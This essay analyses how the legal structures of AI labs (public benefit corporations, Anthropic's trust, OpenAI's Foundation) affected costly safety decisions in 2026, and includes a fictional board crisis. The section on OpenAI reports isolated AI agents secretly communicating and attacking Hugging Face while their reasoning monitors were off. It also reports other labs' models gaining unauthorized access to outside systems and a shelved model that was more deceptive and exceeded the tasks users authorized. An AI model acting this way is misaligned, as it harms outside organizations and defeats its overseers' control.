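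Something similar could happen at Anthropic. Suppose the trust's four directors refused to sell a new model in a large country because its government might use it to monitor dissidents. Anthropic would lose the revenue, its customers there would switch to a less careful lab, and the government might get an equally capable system with fewer restrictions. The trustees would lose no money from this mistake, so they would have less reason to think through the consequences.

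Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter nevertheless considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. This power gave investors a remedy if the trustees' decisions became ruinous, but Fried and Reiter did not think it removed the underlying conflict between mission and profit.

This argument has been much weaker since the listing, because investors now seem to need the founders' support to use the override. Fried and Reiter could reasonably regard the change as a step backwards. But if investors could use the override alone, a bidder could buy enough shares to end the trust, install directors who cared only about profit, and sell at a higher price once earnings rose. Investors would also be most tempted to use it when the trustees were blocking a very profitable model. The founders' 50.1 percent makes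 such a takeover much harder.

The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is also imperfect. Its independent directors could override the owner to protect the social mission, whereas Anthropic's trustees can act only through directors, who have fiduciary duties to stockholders and must consider the financial cost of their decisions. This makes a reckless gesture less likely, though four directors acting in good faith could still misjudge how customers or governments would react.

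Investors in technology companies with unequal voting rights have not generally done badly. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders who controlled these companies usually wanted to make money and owned a lot of stock. Anthropic's trustees own none, so Ritter's figures cannot show how investors fare when trustees like these choose most of the board.

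## What these labs have done when the mission was costly

Decisions in which following the mission would cost a lab money are better evidence of whether a structure protects that mission than share prices, which reveal little. *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital fund Variant, discusses Anthropic's 2026 call for a way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI everywhere. This example doesn't qualify, because such a measure would also have held Anthropic's competitors in place while it was ahead.

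A decision shows that the legal form mattered only if the lab gave something up by making it. The board, or a body such as Anthropic's trust, must have made the decision or brought it about. A comparable ordinary corporation must also have chosen differently, since otherwise the lab may have done what any sensible company would. Boards meet in private, so directors may have done more than the public record shows.

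### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth about $200 million, and its models were the first from a leading lab to run on the government's classified networks. It did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "any lawful use". Officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions.

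Dario Amodei refused the Department of War on February 26, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the next day that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

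Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes to designate it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, finding that the statute covered sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under that ruling, a lab that trains its model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply-chain risk even if its reasons are admirable and its charter includes a public benefit.

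### What the refusal cost

The contract brought in only about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). The designation threatened much more revenue, because defense contractors might stop using Claude altogether. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists some of the damage executives had already seen. One partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, eliminating more than $100 million in expected revenue. Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million were in trouble, and more than 100 business customers had asked what associating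 with Anthropic might mean for them.

The executives were asking a judge to stop the government, so they had reason to stress the worst case. The refusal also had commercial benefits. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores, and Anthropic gained a record number of new users in one day. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) points out that by giving in, Anthropic could have lost the trust of talented staff who had joined because of its promises about safety.

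Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion shortly before the dispute, and in November it went public at nearly four times that. It might have grown even faster without the designation, but it could clearly afford to refuse. The refusal still counts as a costly choice, because Amodei did not know this when he faced the government's threats in February and a serious loss was possible.

### Whether the structure explains the refusal

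It is much harder to show that the board or the legal form was responsible for the decision. Amodei didn't mention the board, the trust or PBC status in his statement. Directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until April, seven weeks later, so the trust could not have imposed the decision through them alone.

An ordinary corporation's board could also have easily defended the refusal by citing the technology's unreliability, the risk of losing staff and the value of a reputation for caution. Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026) described the refusal as part of a wider pushback by American companies against the administration.

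Stockholders put informal pressure on Anthropic. Mathews spoke to six investors in the company and found them divided. One "did not agree" with its position, while another thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it hurt the business. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth and reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side, and two investment firms contacted other investors to look for a solution. Mathews mentions no threat of a lawsuit, the danger Anthropic's founders had cited when explaining why they chose the PBC form.

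PBC status cannot explain why one lab refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI took its place, because both are PBCs. ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha* reports that OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement for use on classified networks. Two labs that are not PBCs fit the idea that the legal form helps a lab refuse. xAI, which had given up its PBC status in 2024, had already signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and Google was reportedly close to one, according to Common Dreams.

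In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the law professor Ofer Eldar and the business scholar Mark Ørberg argue that OpenAI's directors can present a controversial contract as a source of income for the Foundation's charitable work. Anthropic's directors cannot make that argument because the company's trust receives no profits, so they have to judge a contract by whether it fits the company's mission.

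This is a plausible account of how structure could affect a decision, but Eldar and Ørberg cite no director or document showing that anyone reasoned this way. The labs also have different founders, employees and investors, any of which could explain the result. And if surveillance and autonomous weapons count as safety issues, OpenAI's mission-only clause barred its directors from considering the income. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract.

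### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic gave up a different commitment in the same month. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, which could have meant stopping while its competitors carried on. The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, according to Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026).

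An anonymous blog post, *the trust*, dates the change to February 24, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon. According to the post, the new rule requires Anthropic to stop only if it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is material. If that is right, a rival's one-month lead would allow Anthropic to keep developing a model that it would previously have had to pause.

The post also reports an internal explanation from Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then. He reportedly said that the strict rule pushed teams to play down how capable their models were, because an honest assessment might have stopped the work. Nobody has confirmed this account, but any rule that halts a project when its own staff report bad news has this problem.

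The change also has a reasonable public-interest defense, since a lab that pauses alone may only help less careful rivals. The safe harbor would probably protect directors whether they kept the promise or dropped it. But the promise was most valuable when rivals would not stop, so a promise that lapses when rivals are ahead gives the public much less protection.

Public benefit corporation status did not make the promise harder to withdraw. Anthropic had put the promise in a company policy, not its charter, so it could change the wording without asking stockholders. Variant notes that the policy allows for its own amendment, and that OpenAI's framework also allows looser requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

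The two February decisions had different stakes. The limits on military use directly affected one customer, though the government's retaliation also affected others. A unilateral pause could have stopped work on the models that produce nearly all of Anthropic's revenue. The company may keep its commitments only when they put a limited amount of revenue at risk, although no public document shows that money was the reason for the change.

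The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, published a statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and has weakened its commitments while using its reputation to attract investors and staff. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, whose work on takeovers and social commitments is directly relevant to PBCs. A co-founder of xAI and a well-known advocate of faster AI development also signed, so the signatories hardly agree on what a safe company would do.

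### How OpenAI has kept its terms with the states

OpenAI's promises are harder to withdraw because it made many of them to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed the public evidence on 20 of these commitments.

| Verdict | Commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still has the power to appoint the company's directors |
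| Presumed compliant | 8 | Leaders meet regularly with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | The company works to reduce risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety issues |
| Uncertain | 1 | Committees of independent directors exist |
| To be determined | 2 | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission |

"Presumed" means that the group saw no public sign of a breach, so outsiders have to take nearly half of the commitments on trust. The group had campaigned against the restructuring and had reason to look for failures, which makes its five unqualified findings of compliance more credible. Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board soon resolved one of the two open items.

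The most serious doubt about OpenAI concerns the mission-only clause, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that normally read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and OpenAI did not realize its models were responsible until a week after the attack.

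These were all decisions about safety, but employees seem to have made them, and the clause binds directors. It has no effect on a problem that nobody brings to the board. The group could not find out whether the Safety and Security Committee had known about the earlier warnings. The facts are also as consistent with carelessness as with a preference for profit, so they don't establish that any director broke the clause.

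OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI. It said the committee would oversee its investigation, and in August it promised new safeguards, an updated safety framework and slower training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain's review partly supports OpenAI's complaint that California's lawsuit singled it out, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The group still considered OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

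Another concern in the review is that the company's directors may not be independent enough. Two who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Their companies might lose a useful product if a release were delayed, although customers also have reason to want a model that works safely.

The best evidence that OpenAI's structure has affected a decision is the testimony of the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said that, besides the two delays the committee formally requested, its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. A nonprofit body therefore delayed a company's products, and no such role is documented in the Pentagon case. But the public doesn't know which models these were, how long they waited or what the delays cost. If a delay lasted a few days, an ordinary company's safety team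 might have asked for the same. Credit for the delays would also belong to the nonprofit's powers rather than to PBC status, because PBC law doesn't create such a committee.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

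OpenAI gave up the work it had put into the release and any revenue the model would have earned. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, limited the loss when it came out in November. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The decision may not have needed the board. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's safety framework, Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates makes the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release. The company's head of safety explained the decision publicly, and it isn't known whether Kolter's committee had any part in it.

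OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to hold the model back. Its agents had hacked another company two months earlier, and business customers are unlikely to pay for a model that ignores the limits they set. Any AI company in that position might have done the same, so the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI's legal form was the reason, though it is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay for safety.

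### Inflection loses its staff

Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman's PBC, had a mission but no separate body to defend it. According to Variant, its founders and investors held both control and the financial interest. After Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff in 2024, the company's charter still committed it to improving "human well-being and productivity".

If Microsoft had bought Inflection through a merger, the board would have had to balance the three interests and stockholders would normally have voted. Microsoft hired the staff instead, which did not require either.

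A trust like Anthropic's might have objected, but it could not have made anyone stay. OpenAI's board faced the same limit in November 2023. A charity or an ordinary corporation could have lost its staff as Inflection did, so Inflection's case shows more about the limits of corporate control than about the PBC form.

### Lévesque's comparison of three labs

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic more systematically in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). Lévesque described each lab's structure, compared it with what the company had done, and then looked for legal ways to enforce the mission. The comparison is useful because Google's parent is an ordinary corporation, while OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures, and OpenAI's has changed over time.

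All three labs claim to serve humanity, but Lévesque finds that they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favor of financial interests. They do this because they need capital. Anthropic, for instance, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Announcing the study in *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) concluded that corporate structure alone does not force labs to keep their public promises, and that going public would further weaken their incentives to put the mission first. But a listing also gives activist shareholders more opportunities and makes the company liable for more of what it tells investors.

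Three companies are enough to support the narrow conclusion that structure alone does not guarantee good conduct, because one clear failure would disprove a guarantee. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause is a reasonable candidate. Selection also strengthens the conclusion, because people who care about safety are more likely to choose an unusual structure. Their labs should therefore look more careful than Google even if the structure had no effect. If they don't, the structure probably has little effect.

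Three labs are too few to show that such structures cannot withstand financial pressure in general. The labs compete for the same customers, researchers and computing power, so their similar behavior could mean that financial pressure is unusually strong in AI. Structure could still make each lab somewhat more careful than it would otherwise have been, and a comparison of three companies cannot rule that out.

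The Pentagon dispute is also some evidence against the claim that labs always resolve conflicts in favor of money. Lévesque could answer that Anthropic's reputation is worth more than a government contract, but no decision could disprove the claim if every costly refusal is counted afterwards as good business.

Weiss (2026) shares the doubts about mission-minded outsiders, arguing that they often lack the leverage or expertise to counterbalance a start-up's founders and investors. OpenAI's part-time safety committee and Anthropic's trustees, few of whom have a background in AI, fit that description fairly well.

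Examples from other industries are mixed. Ben & Jerry's became part of a new company, Magnum, in 2025, and Magnum removed the independent directors who guarded Ben & Jerry's social mission. The Hershey Trust owns about 8 percent of the chocolate maker's stock but has roughly 81 percent of the votes. With that backing, Hershey's board was able to reject a $23 billion takeover bid in 2016. But when the trust itself tried to sell its shares in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general had to sue to stop it.

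Companies also tend to leave their missions unprotected. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 PBCs then trading on American markets. Only four required more than the usual vote to weaken their mission. Thirteen of the remaining 15 had made other parts of their charters harder to change, so they evidently knew how to protect a clause that they or their investors considered important.

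### Lab leaders ask for legislation

The labs' leaders now also want governments to restrain the labs. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

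A PBC's charter binds only one company, and a careful lab needs a way to stop rivals from exploiting its caution, so Amodei's call for a law does not by itself show that he distrusts Anthropic's structure. Evaluators inside the company are the only part of the plan that thezvi expects Anthropic to adopt on its own, which is consistent with the February change to its pause commitment.

But some of the proposals would be unnecessary if boards were a sufficient check. Government power to block training would apply to Anthropic as well as its competitors, and evaluators inside the lab would give outsiders information that currently reaches the board mainly through managers. Amodei evidently doesn't think the trust and the balancing requirement are enough on their own. Leaders of two PBCs and of a lab inside an ordinary corporation also supported the appeal, so the difference in legal form doesn't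 seem to have led them to different views on whether self-restraint is enough.

The leaders may also have commercial motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules could protect the established labs from competitors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, has no such motive to protect his former employer, but he also thinks only political action will slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Unlike Amodei, he wants Anthropic to refuse on its own to build AI that improves itself.

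A law can also fail if it only enforces what a company chooses to promise. California's SB 53 penalizes developers that break their own published safety frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with that law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain found that this framework leaves out the older one's promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks. Amodei's plan would avoid this problem if the government set the minimum requirements itself.

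Governments can already act faster than a board. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that in June the US Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that Anthropic disabled them for every customer to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. No board at any of these labs is publicly known to have withdrawn its leading models so abruptly.

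For now, the federal government is relying mainly on the companies. On September 29, lab executives and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive the results or punish a breach. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the directors responsible for those audits would be the same people who are already responsible for the public benefit.

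## One crisis decided under five structures

The structures are easiest to compare if the same seven directors face the same crisis under each. The following case and its figures are fictional.

Suppose an AI lab worth $500 billion has finished a new model, and tests suggest a 5 percent chance that it is seriously dangerous. Fixing the model would delay its release by six months and cost $40 billion in sales. The lab has cash for four months, so it would have to raise money before the delay ended. A rival will release a similar model in a month. A large technology company has offered $700 billion for the lab, a 40 percent premium, and would release the model at once.

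The board votes on three proposals: to delay the release, to refuse the offer, and to permanently stop developing models and help another lab that it considers safer. The directors have read the test results and the forecasts, and none of them has a conflict of interest. The ordinary corporation and the plain PBC are both listed companies with no controlling stockholder. The capped-profit structure is the one OpenAI had before October 2025.

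| | Delay the release | Refuse the offer to protect the public | Stop and help a safer lab | Who can replace the directors | Who can sue over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Allowed | Legally risky | Only for a good price, usually with a stockholder vote | Stockholders | Nobody |
| Plain PBC | Allowed | Allowed | For a lower price, usually with a stockholder vote | Stockholders | Stockholders with a large enough stake |
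| Capped-profit structure | Allowed, or required by the mission | Allowed, or required by the mission | Allowed, and promised in some cases | The nonprofit's own board | Chiefly attorneys general |
| OpenAI now | A separate committee can impose it | Stockholders' gain may not count | Needs the Foundation and usually a stockholder vote | Mainly the Foundation | Attorneys general and large stockholders |
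| Anthropic now | Allowed | Allowed, and hard to reverse | Needs the board and usually the founders | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | Stockholders with $2 million in shares |

### Delaying the release

All five boards may delay the model, though the ordinary corporation's directors have the weakest reason on paper. If a disaster destroyed the company, its stockholders would lose at most the $500 billion it is worth. A 5 percent chance of that is an average loss of:

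0.05 × $500 billion = $25 billion

If the $40 billion in sales is lost for good and the lab's costs stay the same, the delay causes an expected loss for stockholders even if it removes all the danger. They would gain only if the chance of disaster were above 8 percent ($40 billion ÷ $500 billion). The result for society may be different because outsiders could lose far more than the company is worth. At the estimated 5 percent chance of disaster, the delay is worthwhile if a disaster would do more than $800 billion of damage in total ($40 billion ÷ 0.05).

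The ordinary board could still delay with little legal risk. Its directors could say that the 5 percent might really be 10, or that many customers would come back after six months, and under the business judgment rule a court would not second-guess those estimates. A PBC's directors could state directly that the danger to the public outweighed the cost. PBC status therefore affects the reasons directors put on record more than it affects what they decide.

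OpenAI's present structure makes a bigger difference. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release even if the company's board votes for it, and the company's directors are not allowed to count the stockholders' $40 billion, which Anthropic's directors must count. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters story on KSL.com, but its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are directors of the company itself. According to loops, the trust chose both.

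In an ordinary corporation or a plain PBC, stockholders bear the whole financial loss. If the lab had OpenAI's current owners, the Foundation would bear $10.4 billion of that loss, Microsoft $10.8 billion, and employees and other investors $18.8 billion. The Foundation's power to choose directors comes from its special shares. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Foundation had ceded 74 percent of its control in the restructuring, but that figure is the share of the stock it does not own.

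Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit's share of the $40 billion loss depended on whether the company had earned enough for investors to reach their caps. If it had not, the nonprofit would have borne about $800 million, because it reportedly had a 2 percent share of profits below the caps. If it had, the nonprofit would have borne nearly all of the loss.

At Anthropic, some of those who would lose the most have almost no vote. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of a company worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If they owned the same percentages of the fictional lab, each would bear at least $3.6 billion of its loss. The seven founders would together bear about as much as either company, and the trustees would bear none of it. The founders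 also agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, so a six-month delay that began on the first day of trading could end before they could sell those shares.

### Refusing the takeover

PBC status makes the clearest difference when the board receives the $700 billion offer. Suppose the board's bankers think the lab will never be worth that much on its own. An ordinary board may refuse a price it considers too low, but here it could honestly refuse only because the buyer would endanger the public. Craigslist's directors lost in court when they used a poison pill for a similar reason. A PBC's directors can state the reason openly and weigh the danger against the $200 billion premium.

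*Drakes Landing* supports them only indirectly, because MPower's board had accepted a deal and the stockholders who sued wanted a better one. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) warns against reading too much into the ruling, which rested heavily on what the plaintiffs had conceded or failed to allege.

A poison pill would add more uncertainty. Since *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), Delaware courts have asked whether directors who adopt such a defense had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company, and whether their response was proportionate. A PBC's board could argue that a threat to its public benefit counts. Section 365(a) makes that argument plausible, but the court in *Drakes Landing* did not rule on it.

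The plain PBC's directors also have to keep their seats for their refusal to hold. The buyer could offer the $700 billion directly to the stockholders, who could then elect directors willing to drop the poison pill. Delaware law by default lets holders of a majority of the votes act by written consent without a meeting, though many listed companies' charters forbid this. The new directors would owe the same balancing duty, and the safe harbor would protect an informed decision to sell just as it protected the old board's informed refusal.

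Stronger defenses are hard to add at that point. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first draft prospectus had no special share for the founders, and that the company added one before selling stock to the public. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to secure similar control seven years late and now face a lawsuit in the Court of Chancery.

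Under Anthropic's structure, the buyer could acquire every Class A share and still have only 49.9 percent of the general votes. Buying Amazon's and Google's Class N shares would not raise that percentage. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, but the founders' share would gain votes to match. A merger would need approval from the founders and from the board, most of whose members the trust chooses.

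The founders might be tempted to sell, since their stake of about 9 percent would bring them roughly $18 billion of the premium, or $2.6 billion each before the gifts they have pledged. If they refused, an investor might try to sue them as controlling stockholders, because the safe harbor covers directors' decisions and, as Gibson Dunn points out, does not settle claims about a controller's own duties. The suit would probably fail, since Delaware courts generally let controlling stockholders decline to sell.

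OpenAI's directors may have a duty, as well as a right, to refuse the offer. If selling to a careless buyer is a safety issue, they cannot consider the stockholders' $200 billion premium, and must reject the sale if they think it would harm the mission. The Foundation must also approve any sale. Its directors would have a less obvious temptation to agree, because the Foundation's 26 percent of the premium is $52 billion, which could pay for a great deal of charity.

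The buyer would also lose time. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and the notice does not count as filed until it contains all required information. A buyer hoping to release the model before the rival would have at most about nine days left.

The old nonprofit board could have refused for any reason that served the mission, and investors could not have voted it out. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that such insulation also protects a board that is incompetent or has misunderstood its mission.

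### Which steps need a stockholder vote

Delaware law lets a board delay a product or turn down a merger without asking stockholders. Stockholders normally vote on whether to approve a merger, a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets (section 271 of Delaware's corporation law), or a dissolution (section 275), in which the company closes, provides for its debts and distributes what remains. The board usually has to propose the step first, and holders of a majority of all eligible votes must then approve it.

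Dissolution needs a majority of all voting shares, so a stockholder who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes no. If a lab has 100 voting shares and the holders of 70 vote, a proposal to dissolve that wins 45 to 25 still fails because it needs 51 votes.

PBC status does not add or remove votes, so a PBC's directors cannot dissolve the company for humanity's sake if the holders of most of the voting power object.

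Whether a sale covers "substantially all" of a company's assets depends on how important the sold assets are to the business as well as on their price. In *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), the Court of Chancery held that a conglomerate could sell its oil business without a vote. The business made up about a quarter of the company's assets and brought in about 15 percent of its revenue. An AI lab that sold its only leading model might be selling nearly its whole business, even if it kept its offices and cash. Lending a few safety researchers to another lab, or granting it a non-exclusive license, would probably not need a vote.

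### Stopping for good

The directors of an ordinary corporation could stop developing models if they thought the work had no commercial future, but they could not give the work to another lab purely for the public's good. They would have to sell it, and if they sold control of the company for cash, the Revlon rule would require them to seek the best price. They would have more freedom in a merger where the safer lab paid with its own shares, because the rule generally does not apply if the combined company has no controlling owner.

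A PBC's directors could accept a lower price from the safer lab, but they probably could not forgo payment entirely. They must still weigh the stockholders' financial interests, and the safe harbor does not cover waste, which Gibson Dunn describes as a company getting "literally nothing for what it gave." The directors could reply that progress towards the public benefit is itself a return, though no court has decided whether it counts. A modest payment, or a share of the other lab's later profits, would make their legal position much safer.

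If it closed the lab, a company with commitments like Anthropic's, which total about $895 billion according to The Tech Portal, would have to pay or provide for its creditors' claims before distributing anything to stockholders. It could not avoid those claims by giving its assets to another lab.

Only OpenAI's old structure combined a published promise to help a safer project with a rule that ranked this promise above profit. The business was a limited liability company managed by the nonprofit, so sections 271 and 275 did not give its investors a vote. Any right to withhold consent would have come from their contracts. But the promise covered only a safety-conscious project close to artificial general intelligence, and a 5 percent chance that OpenAI's own model was dangerous would not have shown that another lab had met those conditions. The directors could still have chosen to help if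 they thought it served the mission.

It is unclear how much of that promise remains. Delaware's attorney general required the new company to use the OpenAI Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025), but OpenAI has since reportedly dropped the promise itself.

The Foundation can now veto a sale of "material assets", a lower threshold than "substantially all", so it could block some transfers that stockholders would have no vote on. It cannot approve a dissolution alone. If each ordinary share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26 percent and Microsoft's 27 percent would be just enough to approve one. Without Microsoft, the Foundation would need slightly more than half of the shares held by employees and other investors. These stockholders could vote purely for their own financial interests, because the mission-only clause binds directors, not stockholders.

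Dissolving Anthropic would require its trust and founders to agree. Four directors chosen by the trust could propose a dissolution, and the founders, with 50.1 percent of the vote, would normally decide whether it passed. Four directors and four founders might therefore be enough to close a company worth more than $1 trillion, unless the charter or the founders' own agreement requires a larger majority. If the present charter keeps a rule from the earlier one, Anthropic would also have to notify the trustees before transferring a sufficiently capable model to another lab.

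No vote could make the researchers follow their work to the safer lab. If they joined the reckless buyer instead, they could probably build something similar there.

### If the board prefers to release

Now suppose that the directors want to launch on schedule. Their best argument is that the rival will release a similar model in a month. How good it is depends on whether the two models could fail independently. If each has a separate 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is:

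1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent

Holding back one model would then cut the risk almost in half during the delay. But if both models have the same flaw, the delay would postpone the public's exposure to it by only a month, until the rival's launch.

Hardly anyone could stop an ordinary corporation or a plain PBC from launching. Stockholders could replace the board, but most would have little financial reason to. A PBC stockholder with a large enough stake could ask a court for an injunction, but the safe harbor would protect directors who had studied the tests.

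The directors would be more exposed if they had ignored safety altogether. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, who allegedly had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. Directors have this duty of oversight whether or not their company is a PBC. Claims that they breached it tend to reach court only after people have been hurt.

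The capped-profit structure had a similar gap in oversight of the nonprofit's board. The board could overrule executives who wanted to launch, but if it favored the launch, only an attorney general was in a strong position to object.

OpenAI's present structure has a more direct check, because the safety committee can halt the release without replacing anyone. The company's directors would have to justify the launch by its effect on the mission, but they could easily do so with the argument about the rival. Fortune reports that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings and removed every reference to safety in the 2025 form.

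Stockholders could sue more easily at Anthropic, because the threshold for suing is much lower at a listed company. OpenAI does not plan to go public until next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). At either company, a decision that the directors had studied would be hard to overturn.

Anthropic's trustees could not cancel the launch themselves, because they influence the company mainly through their advice and their choice of directors, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). With the founders in favor of launching, the trustees would probably need all four of their directors to vote for a delay. If those directors refused, the trustees would have a few weeks to find replacements who could understand the test results and act on them. In thezvi's reading, the founders could meanwhile ask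 employees to help them overrule the trust.

### If the lab needs money within weeks

Suppose instead that the lab's cash will last three weeks, and the only willing lender insists on releasing the model immediately. Any of the five boards could refuse. But if the lab then went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell the model for as much as possible, perhaps to the same lender the board had turned away, so refusing the loan might not keep the model off the market.

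MPower's rescue is a useful precedent for the plain PBC. MPower's board took one day to approve the first terms of the deal that gave two funds control, and investors with roughly 30 percent of the stock later sued and lost. Gibson Dunn notes that the court repeated that a director does not have a conflict merely because the other side chose them, so a lender's appointees might be able to vote on such a deal.

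PBC status would help if the board could choose between lenders. A PBC board could give control to a careful lender on worse terms, whereas the Revlon rule would make an ordinary board seek the best terms for stockholders. With only one lender, the two boards would be in nearly the same position.

A lender could not easily buy control of OpenAI because the Foundation must approve most new stock that votes on directors, though its agreement with the California Attorney General makes an exception for Class B shares issued in an acquisition. The company's directors could not treat stockholders' losses in a bankruptcy as a reason to release the model. They could consider whether humanity would be better off if OpenAI survived, so a lender's threat could still affect their decision. The capped-profit structure also kept control away from lenders, but according to OpenAI it had made investors harder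 to find.

Anthropic can sell any number of Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent, so its financial backers must apply pressure through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A six-month delay could make Anthropic miss such targets when it needed the money.

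Broadcom's notes put less strain on Anthropic's cash. They finance its use of chips, and the 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic had borrowed the full $42 billion, six months of interest would add about $1.9 billion to what it owed.

Anthropic is in a much stronger financial position than the fictional lab. The Tech Portal reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its share sale, and that $69.8 billion of its spending commitments fell due within the following 12 months. It could probably get through a six-month delay without asking a lender's permission.
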